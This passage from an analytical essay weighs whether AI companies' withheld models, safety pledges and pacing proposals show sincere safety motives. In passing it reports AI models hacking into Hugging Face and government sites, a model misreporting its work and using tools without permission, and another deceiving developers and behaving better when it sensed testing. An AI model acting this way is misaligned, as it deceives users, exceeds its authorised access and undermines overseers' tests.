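The same timing may have benefited OpenAI. AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House the next day, as Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, and Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. During a test of their hacking skills over the summer, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). It had since disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization,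 and it had paused training of its most advanced models.

#### How the news came out

Zeff's article in the Wall Street Journal appeared before OpenAI announced anything, but it included an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The company therefore knew about the story and helped to shape it, so the timing doesn't show that a journalist uncovered a private sacrifice. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision the same day.

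OpenAI may have offered the story to the newspaper, or it may have agreed to the interview after someone leaked the news. In August it had given Axios a similar story, telling the outlet about safety concerns over GPT-6 Astra before telling anyone else (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). If employees forced the September disclosure, the decision is better evidence of OpenAI's motives.

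#### Would any company have shelved it?

Businesses don't want software that misreports its own work or uses tools without permission. A car manufacturer that finds faulty brakes before a launch will usually fix them, whatever it thinks about road safety. OpenAI had a good model on the market and expected a better one soon, so even a company that was insincere about safety might well have skipped releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to avoid complaints and lawsuits.

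The case would be stronger evidence if the faults had mainly endangered people who were not customers. Deceiving users harms paying customers. Using unsafe outside tools can also harm strangers, but after the summer's break-ins it would have harmed OpenAI too.

OpenAI's treatment of the model it was already selling is another reason for caution. On the day of the Journal's story, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI kept selling the model. The company may have had good reason, since the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation and had behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests. But withdrawing a product that customers already use costs much more than canceling an update,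 so it would have been better evidence of sincerity.

### How the three cases do on the four tests

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company expect nobody to notice? | No | No | Unclear |
| Did the decision-makers lose much themselves? | No | Very little | Very little |
| Did they act before the benefits were foreseeable? | Partly | No | No |
| Would an insincere company have lost more? | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

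The personal losses were small in every case. OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders when it announced GPT-2, and Altman had no shares in the company as of February 2026. Even if withholding Mythos cost Anthropic $630 million, the largest loss in the table of estimates, the average founder's share of that loss was about $9 million, compared with a stake worth at least $14 billion.

GPT-2 is the strongest case on foresight, because OpenAI had the least reason to expect a large private benefit. No laboratory had yet won worldwide attention by withholding a language model, although OpenAI's briefings show that it hoped for some attention. By 2026 Anthropic had that example to learn from, and one of its founders, Clark, had made the case for holding back GPT-2.

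Holding back Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra may have had a drawback that matters more to insincere companies than to sincere ones, because warning that a model threatens the world's software invites regulation. Build Fast with AI reports that Mythos led the Trump administration to consider reviewing advanced models before their release. An insincere company that wanted to be left alone would have regretted this, while a sincere one might have welcomed it. But a company that expected to meet the new rules more easily than its rivals could also have welcomed them, whatever its motives.

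Unlike a warning that a model is too good at hacking, OpenAI's admission that its model deceived users did not advertise the model's power. It also drew some harsh coverage, such as Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Publicity therefore explains OpenAI's decision less well than Anthropic's, while ordinary quality control explains it better.

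### Why repetition weakens the signal

Suppose that withholding a model costs a company 100, and that a sincere company values the gain in safety at 80. If the press and the public respond well, any company that withholds a model gains another 150. Before anyone has tried it, companies might put the chance of a good response at 30 percent, which makes the expected benefit 45. Only a sincere company then withholds its model, because 80 plus 45 exceeds the cost and 45 alone does not. Now suppose one company tries it and the response is good. If other companies raise their estimate to 80 percent, the expected benefit rises to 120, and insincere companies withhold models too. Withholding a model then no longer shows that a company is sincere, even though it costs as much as before.

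On April 14, 2026, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it would offer a version of GPT-5.4 with advanced hacking abilities only to vetted users. Ten days later TIME published an article on the trend of restricting access to powerful models, which CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarizes. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a delay of several weeks and kept its most advanced hacking abilities for selected users. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that Altman told customers they would find the model "worth the wait", so OpenAI was using the delay to promote the model.

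The later cases may be as sincere as the earlier ones, because models became much better at hacking during the year, which gave careful companies more reason to hold them back. But as withholding becomes more common, outsiders find it harder to tell which companies are careful. Withholding can also become a norm that companies follow mainly to avoid looking reckless, like the applicants in Spence's model of the job market who all study to avoid looking weak.

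Withholding a model could again become good evidence of motive if the public loses interest. If the tenth withheld model benefits its developer by only 60, an insincere company will no longer give up 100 to withhold it, while a sincere one will. Long delays that nobody writes about may therefore become better evidence of motive than publicized ones.

### Does the motive matter if the danger is real?

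Defenders of these companies can reply that the technical evidence justifies withholding a dangerous model, whatever the developer hoped to gain. If Anthropic's caution prevents a break-in at a bank, the bank is just as safe even if the company was thinking of its own share price. The evidence in 2026 was substantial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Stratechery sympathizes with the cynics but accepts that the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos may have justified a cautious release.

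This is a good defense of the decisions, but it does not show that the companies were sincere. Strong evidence of danger can make withholding less informative about motive, because an insincere company also wants to avoid lawsuits, a government ban and the loss of its customers. The evidence does rule out the accusation that a company invented the danger to attract attention.

Motive matters more when the danger is uncertain, or when only the company can see the evidence. Most of the test results behind these three decisions came from the developers. A company that holds back a model when the risk is obvious and delay would do it little harm might still release one when the risk is ambiguous and a rival is about to overtake it. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra and doubts that it did so merely for publicity. But he argues that governments should assess such models and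 decide whether they are safe enough to release.

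## What do refused and reversed sacrifices show?

Holding back Mythos or GPT-6.1 Astra was a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause in development would have been. A company's refusal to make a larger sacrifice is also evidence of its motives. If a sincere company would probably have made the sacrifice, the refusal should make observers less confident that this company is sincere.

How much less depends on how likely a sincere company was to make the sacrifice. The table covers a company that refuses to pause development unilaterally. It assumes that the observer starts at even odds that the company is sincere, and that an insincere company would have a 5 percent chance of pausing.

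| Chance that a sincere company would pause | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Confidence in sincerity after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 49% |

A critic who assumes the top row and a defender who assumes the bottom one will draw different conclusions from the same refusal. They usually disagree about whether a lone pause would make anyone safer. Suppose a pause costs a company 100, and a sincere company values the gain in safety at 150 if its rivals pause too but only 20 if they carry on. It will pause with its rivals but not alone. An insincere company will give the same explanation for refusing, so an observer has to check whether the explanation is true and whether the company acts as if it believes it.

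Unlike a company that refuses a sacrifice at the start, one that breaks a promise has already benefited from making it. People may have taken jobs there, or seen less need for regulation, because they expected the company to keep its word.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of model capability with the protections each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

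The promise cost little to make but could have been very expensive to keep, so it looked like a tied-hands cost. But Anthropic could always revise the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea for such policies and later joined Anthropic, led the drafting of the version that dropped the promise. Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had firmly promised to pause alone, "and Anthropic is responsible for that".

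Some employees encouraged that impression. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, told one online critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic loosened some details before it dropped the main promise. In October 2024 it extended one of the intervals that triggered a full assessment of its models, from three months to six. It also stopped treating the ability to replicate autonomously as an automatic trigger for stronger protections. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching that stage. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company called the 2023 version "outdated" and said it had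 changed how the levels worked in October 2024. Anthropic also said its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised.

The same release shows that the policy influenced Anthropic's decisions somewhat. Anthropic was not certain that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, but it applied them as a precaution. Karnofsky says that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. The work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the new filters sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests.

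### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Keeping catastrophic risk low now falls mainly under the industry recommendations, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic instead promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

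Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Karnofsky adds that the evidence of danger would probably be too ambiguous for a pause to persuade anyone. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in that position would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

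The next level of protection would probably have required Anthropic to stop government-backed hackers from stealing its models. The company's leaders thought their models might need this within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years.

Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and deciding that it had could have stopped the company's work. In his most revealing argument, Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. This is a serious flaw in a promise that a company enforces on itself, but Anthropic could also have addressed it by letting an independent body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's case for removing the pause altogether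 therefore depends on his other arguments, that pausing alone would achieve little and might backfire.

Karnofsky works at the company and is married to its president, so he has a large personal interest in it. His account still includes admissions that a publicist would have left out, such as the pressure on risk assessments and his belief that such a policy would not get any leading AI company to pause alone for long.

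### How much should the reversal count?

There is little sign that dropping the promise hurt Anthropic commercially. Its annual revenue rate more than tripled between February and the middle of the year. But the new policy came out on the day that Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and within three days the company was famous for refusing the Pentagon. Nobody can say how customers and recruits would have reacted to the reversal without that publicity. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since February 2025, so the company probably didn't devise it in response to the ultimatum.

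The lasting damage is to Anthropic's credibility. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for a promise it should never have made. A company that found one promise easy to drop will find it harder to persuade people with the next. Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took about a year. Yet the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions since February, though some of those changes may have been minor.

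Announcing the change early counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor. An insincere company would have had reason to leave the promise in place, and enjoy the good reputation that came with it, until the day it had to pause. But Anthropic thought that day might come fairly soon.

An observer should judge the promise and the reversal together. Suppose a sincere company would have made the promise with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.5. An observer who was 50 percent confident that Anthropic was sincere should then have become about 62 percent confident when it made the promise in 2023. Now suppose that, having made the promise, a sincere company would have dropped it by 2026 with probability 0.5, because it found Karnofsky's arguments convincing, and an insincere one with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio for the whole sequence is 0.40 divided by 0.45, or about 0.9,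 so the observer ends at 47 percent. On these figures, the reversal cancels the 2023 increase in confidence and leaves the observer only slightly less confident than before the promise.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

OpenAI made a comparable promise in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, which limited what OpenAI would give up. If the company's total supply tripled, the team's share would fall below 7 percent.

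The announcement brought OpenAI publicity and helped it recruit alignment researchers right away, while most of the cost would come later. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised share and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. One source said OpenAI had never clearly explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. The company published no accounting at the time, so outsiders could not tell how far short it fell.

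A shortage of chips could explain a delay, and the four years had not ended. But after OpenAI dissolved the team, it was hard to see how the company could still keep its promise. A sincere company that changed its mind would also have had good reason to say so, as Anthropic later did, since other people's plans for safety research might depend on the promise. An insincere company would prefer silence, because it could keep the credit without keeping the promise. If Fortune's sources were right, an observer might put the chance of such conduct at 20 percent for a sincere company and 60 percent for an insincere one, which would lower a 50 percent estimate of sincerity to 25 percent.

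Competition seems to have weakened safety practices at several companies. Obsolete notes that in 2025 Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to the Financial Times. This supports Anthropic's claim that careful behavior is hard to sustain alone. It also means a company's promise is most informative when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage, which is when companies have tended to abandon theirs.

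### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents behaving the same way could take over much of the internet.

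Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that the second step needed the whole industry, and that some forms of it would need government support because they might otherwise be illegal. Competition law restricts agreements in which rivals limit what they produce.

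On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law and announced further steps that Anthropic would take alone. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that these include a delay of at least six weeks in the next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

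| | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Gives METR staff employee-like access | A legal requirement for every frontier company |
| Using a new model for AI research | Waits 14 days | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Rate of progress | Delays one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Common limits on the pace of development |
| Relations with China | Argues for an agreement and for export controls | An agreement between governments |

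The 14-day wait is small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The slowdown would be even smaller than that, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei called the wait a "first small step" and an experiment.

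Delaying the next model is probably the more expensive of the two measures. If releasing it six weeks earlier would have raised sales by 10 percent during those weeks, the delay costs Anthropic about $540 million in revenue at its mid-2026 rate, or $270 million in profit if half of that revenue is profit. The delay would cost much more if a rival used the time to overtake Anthropic, and much less if Anthropic lacked the chips to start in November anyway. Internal schedules from before the announcement could settle whether it had the chips.

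Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, adding more than $100 billion to the company's value. A single day's rise can have many causes, and Amodei could not have counted on it, but it suggests that shareholders expected the voluntary steps to cost little or a law along these lines to suit Anthropic.

### When is a conditional offer sincere?

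Both sincere and insincere companies can offer to slow down if their rivals do, but an insincere company usually hopes its rivals will refuse. Suppose each company would lose 20 if they all slowed down, and a sincere company values the resulting safety at 80. A company that makes the offer also gains 5 in goodwill, whether or not its rivals accept.

A sincere company always makes the offer, because it gains 60 from an agreement. An insincere company loses 20 if its rivals accept, so it makes the offer only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is below 25 percent. At a 10 percent chance, for example, it expects to gain 3. The offer is therefore good evidence of sincerity only if the company had reason to think its rivals might accept and it could not easily back out afterward.

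Anthropic's rivals gave encouraging replies. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes other leading AI executives joining the call, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk both responded favorably. But they gave up nothing by agreeing in public, since any firm limit would still need the government's help. An insincere company could have expected its rivals to praise the plan and nobody to carry it out.

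Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal, and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Limiting every company's speed can protect the leader's position. In the example above, if an agreement preserved a lead worth 30 to an insincere Anthropic, the company would gain 10 from acceptance, so it would make the offer whatever it expected its rivals to say. Amodei's description fits this possibility, since he wrote that coordination would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karnofsky, however, argues that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. Anthropic's lead makes its offer more useful to the world, but weaker as evidence of its motives.

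#### A binding trigger

A company can make a conditional offer more convincing by stating in advance exactly what would oblige it to act. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy contains two such promises. Both concern models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to delay until it matches them.

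Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met either condition, and both require evidence about rivals that it will rarely have. Even a clear lead might not produce much delay. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) expects Anthropic's lead at the critical moment to be less than a month. Karnofsky describes these clauses as an attempt to signal intentions rather than a robust solution, and thinks both their benefits and drawbacks are fairly small.

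A stronger version would name the companies, the length of the delay and the body that verifies compliance. For example, Anthropic could sign a contract to delay its next training run by 60 days once OpenAI and Google signed the same terms, with an outside body checking compliance and a large deposit at stake. It could also ask the Justice Department whether the arrangement would break competition law. A company that didn't really want a delay would avoid these steps, because they might lead to one.

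#### Work on making agreement likelier

A company that refuses to slow down alone because its rivals would not stop should be willing to spend heavily on changing what its rivals do. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. The draft bill it circulated in Congress, which leaked a month after Amodei's first essay, left out the proposals on pacing. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said some of those ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legislation. That is plausible, since only a few weeks had passed. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers treat a draft as a statement of what a company wants, so offering such a weak one as late as September was a bad sign.

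Amodei's November outline is much closer to his stated aims. It includes speed limits and pacing and, unlike the leaked draft, would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. He also wrote that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. But Amodei published the outline after weeks of criticism, so it is weaker evidence than the company's private lobbying will be. If Anthropic's representatives trade away the speed limit for protection from state laws, the outline will have been mostly a public gesture.

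### Has Anthropic done enough to change the race?

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his username, So8res (2026), he argues that Anthropic has failed by its own standards. He notes that leaders of AI companies admit there is a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building them by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares doesn't claim to know whether that is moral, but he argues that if you take on such a responsibility, you must also "do everything in your power" to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

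One of Soares's examples is a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

The usual defense, that a lone sacrifice would be futile, doesn't answer this criticism. Answering a question plainly is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, and it could make voters and politicians more willing to slow every company down. If a sincere leader would very probably have answered plainly, failing to do so is stronger evidence of insincerity than refusing an expensive pause of doubtful value. But plain speaking has risks for a chief executive about to sell shares, and one evasive interview is a small sample.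 Anthropic's prospectus, filed the following month, did list human extinction among its risks, and Amodei had just published an essay urging the industry to slow down.

A broader group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The signatories urge people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

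The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Soares. Others are campaigners for a pause, the founder of an AI company who opposes slowing down, and a co-founder of xAI. People with such different aims are unlikely to share a single bias, although some of them compete with Anthropic. The statement collects existing complaints and contains no new evidence, so the number of signatures should not change an observer's view much. The word "quietly" fits the 2025 changes better than version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and explained at length.

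Amodei's defense is that Anthropic changes its rivals' behavior by competing with them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. He acknowledges that the method works best for a leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can make it safe. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

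Some evidence supports Amodei. GovAI reports that safety frameworks from Anthropic and other developers became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives the company useful political influence. The promise to stop is much weaker evidence, because it depends on what Amodei believes, which outsiders cannot check, and because Anthropic has already withdrawn a more specific promise to pause.

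A company can use the same defense to excuse almost any refusal. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the author's time at Anthropic, from October 2024 to the summer of 2026, which included leading a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh believes the founders were sincere and Amodei cares deeply about the world. But if employees think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises become easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind. If that account is right, a sincere Anthropic and an insincere one would refuse many of the same sacrifices.

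Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the call for an international slowdown is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will require many years, whereas Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A sincere person who shared Amodei's estimate could reject Lifland's plan. That person would find it harder to justify keeping the voluntary wait at 14 days if Anthropic's lead grew to several months, because the company could then wait much longer without being overtaken.

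## Which motive does a real sacrifice reveal?

Suppose Anthropic lengthened its 14-day wait to several months without telling anyone outside the company, and the delay cost each founder $1 billion they had expected to keep. Neither greed nor publicity would explain the delay. The founders must have valued something more than the money, but we could not tell from the delay alone whether that was safety.

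Dividing companies into sincere and insincere ones makes this gap easy to miss. Influence and prestige are private benefits, so a founder who gives up a fortune solely to gain power is still insincere. But observers tend to count costs and benefits in dollars, and in dollars that founder has made a real sacrifice. People rarely make this mistake about politicians. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money running for president in 2019 and 2020, and few people took that as evidence that he didn't want power.

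### Money, control, credit and help for a rival

The table shows which sacrifices help to separate someone who mainly wants safer AI from someone with a different main motive.

| Sacrifice | Wealth | Power | Fame or a place in history | Beating a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving away money | Yes | No | No | No |
| Giving up control | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
| Letting others take the credit | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Partly |
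| Helping a rival at one's own expense | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |

Giving up control doesn't rule out a desire for money or fame, because a leader can keep the shares and may be admired for stepping down. Helping a rival is a demanding test because it can give away customers, influence and a lead together. But it can also win admiration, so someone who wants fame might still do it. Even helping in secret doesn't fully rule out that motive, since a leader who hopes to impress historians can leave the records to an archive.

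Gifts of money reveal little about whether a founder wants power, because a founder can give away most of a fortune and still control the company.

| Founder's main motive | Observer's estimate before the gift | Chance that such a founder makes the gift | Observer's estimate after the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Wealth | 30% | 5% | 4% |
| Power | 20% | 50% | 24% |
| Fame | 10% | 60% | 14% |

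The gift almost rules out wealth as the founder's motive, but it makes power slightly more likely. Further gifts would do little to distinguish safety from power, because founders with either motive are about equally willing to make them. The founder might also hand control to an independent body. If founders who want safety or fame would do this 30 percent of the time, those who want wealth 10 percent, and those who want power 2 percent, the handover would lower the estimated probability that the founder wants power to 2 percent and raise the one for safety to 77 percent. The pledge by Anthropic's founders resembles the gift more than the handover, because they can keep their say in the controlling vote.

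An offer to give up control is also weaker evidence when it comes early. Nonzero's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor* argues that someone who planned to take over a group would be accommodating at first and reveal their ambition only after gaining enough influence. Its example is Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, when he acknowledged AI's dangers and encouraged lawmakers to regulate OpenAI. A leader who didn't seek power might have said the same things, so the testimony is almost no evidence either way. Accepting strict limits after a company has become powerful is much better evidence of its motives.

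In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Someone determined to win would hate to keep this promise but could easily make it, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough. By June 2026, Stratechery considered that OpenAI had lost its lead, but OpenAI was still competing. It could say that no rival had met the conditions.

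Anthropic's treatment of rivals who use Claude fits more than one motive. The company expected the limits on Fable's help with building rival language models to affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic. In November some users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. A company would withhold those skills from other developers whether it wanted to slow a dangerous race or win it. A wish to win is a poor explanation, though, if Anthropic's own researchers accept the same limits.

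The delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 is somewhat better evidence, because it slows Anthropic itself. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment. A company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to lose that time, unless it could not have used the time anyway. A wish for approval is harder to rule out, because the announcement came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it once counted as its closest ally (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If Anthropic shared whatever it learned about alignment during the delay with OpenAI and Google, ambition would be a less plausible motive.

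### Seeking power for the sake of safety

Someone may want power in order to make AI safe, so safety and power are not always competing motives. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery described Anthropic in roughly these terms in June 2026. He thinks the company really believes that it alone takes superintelligent AI seriously enough, and justifies one self-serving decision after another on that basis.

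One of Thompson's examples is customer data. With Fable, Anthropic announced that it would keep all usage data for 30 days, even from business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to stop people from getting around the model's safeguards and would not train on it. Thompson points out that such data is extremely valuable for training and that Anthropic offered no guarantee, such as storing the data with a third party. He suspects that the company will eventually train on it and give safety as the reason. Third-party storage could have preserved most of the security benefit while removing the temptation to train on the data, so a company interested only in security would have had less reason to avoid it.

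Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and has often been right. He respects how well Anthropic's beliefs and business fit together but also fears it, because people can't opt out of AI the way they can choose not to buy a smartphone. His conclusion that Anthropic's leaders effectively want power over everyone goes further than his evidence. He bases it partly on the Pentagon dispute and the limits on rivals' use of Claude, but many suppliers restrict how customers use their products. Anthropic has also asked Congress to limit its speed, which seems unlikely for a company that wants the final say over AI.

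Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) that the company's policy staff explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI. An adviser with that much influence would lose little by handing decisions to the government. Vendrov describes an organization that gathers power whenever it can without looking like "the bad guys", or at least worse than Altman.

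He writes that Anthropic has made serious sacrifices and that many people there wholeheartedly pursue the good, and he does not accuse the company of faking its principles. In his account, they want to look good to themselves, to one another, to thinkers they admire and to history. This weakens the argument for trusting hidden sacrifices, because a sacrifice that nobody else sees can still help people think well of themselves.

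Observers could test Vendrov's explanation. If Anthropic mainly needs to look better than OpenAI, its standards should slip when OpenAI's do, and it should neglect dangers that its staff and admirers seldom discuss. If it mainly wants safety, its safety spending should depend on the size of each danger. Anthropic cited its rivals' behavior when it dropped its promise to pause, which is consistent with Vendrov's explanation but also with a sincere belief that pausing while rivals continued would be useless. Vendrov held a junior position at Anthropic for about eight months, when it was far smaller, so he is a better witness to its early culture than to its conduct in 2026.

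CA23 tries to infer Anthropic's strategy from its actions. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use its lead for alignment research, and finally build superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that removes the danger from other AI projects. CA23 rejects this strategy but lists several arguments for it: lasting safety is very hard to achieve, few other groups have a complete plan, and the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. CA23 also suggests that people today are not very moral, which might lead Anthropic to seek power instead of leaving it to others.

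These arguments could persuade someone with no personal wish to rule, who might then refuse to give up control because they expected a less careful successor. The refusal is therefore only moderate evidence of selfish ambition. This is why, in the numerical example, founders who want safety have only a 30 percent chance of handing over control.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks good intentions matter less here than they seem to. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) responds to the writer Scott Alexander, who wants to leave room for careful companies to race ahead and then spend their lead on safety. Buterin argues that this plan amounts to openly seeking dominance for one's own side, since both start from the belief that "we are the good guys". He recalls Alexander's earlier praise for "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better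 for people who are right. Racing for power works about as well for anyone, so it doesn't help distinguish good people from bad ones.

### Leaders who believe their own story

Tests designed to catch liars do not catch people who are mistaken about their own motives. In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that evolution may favor self-deception because people who believe their own story deceive others more easily. A leader who sincerely thinks the company's success is good for the world may make sacrifices in private, give away a fortune, and welcome inspectors, expecting them to agree.

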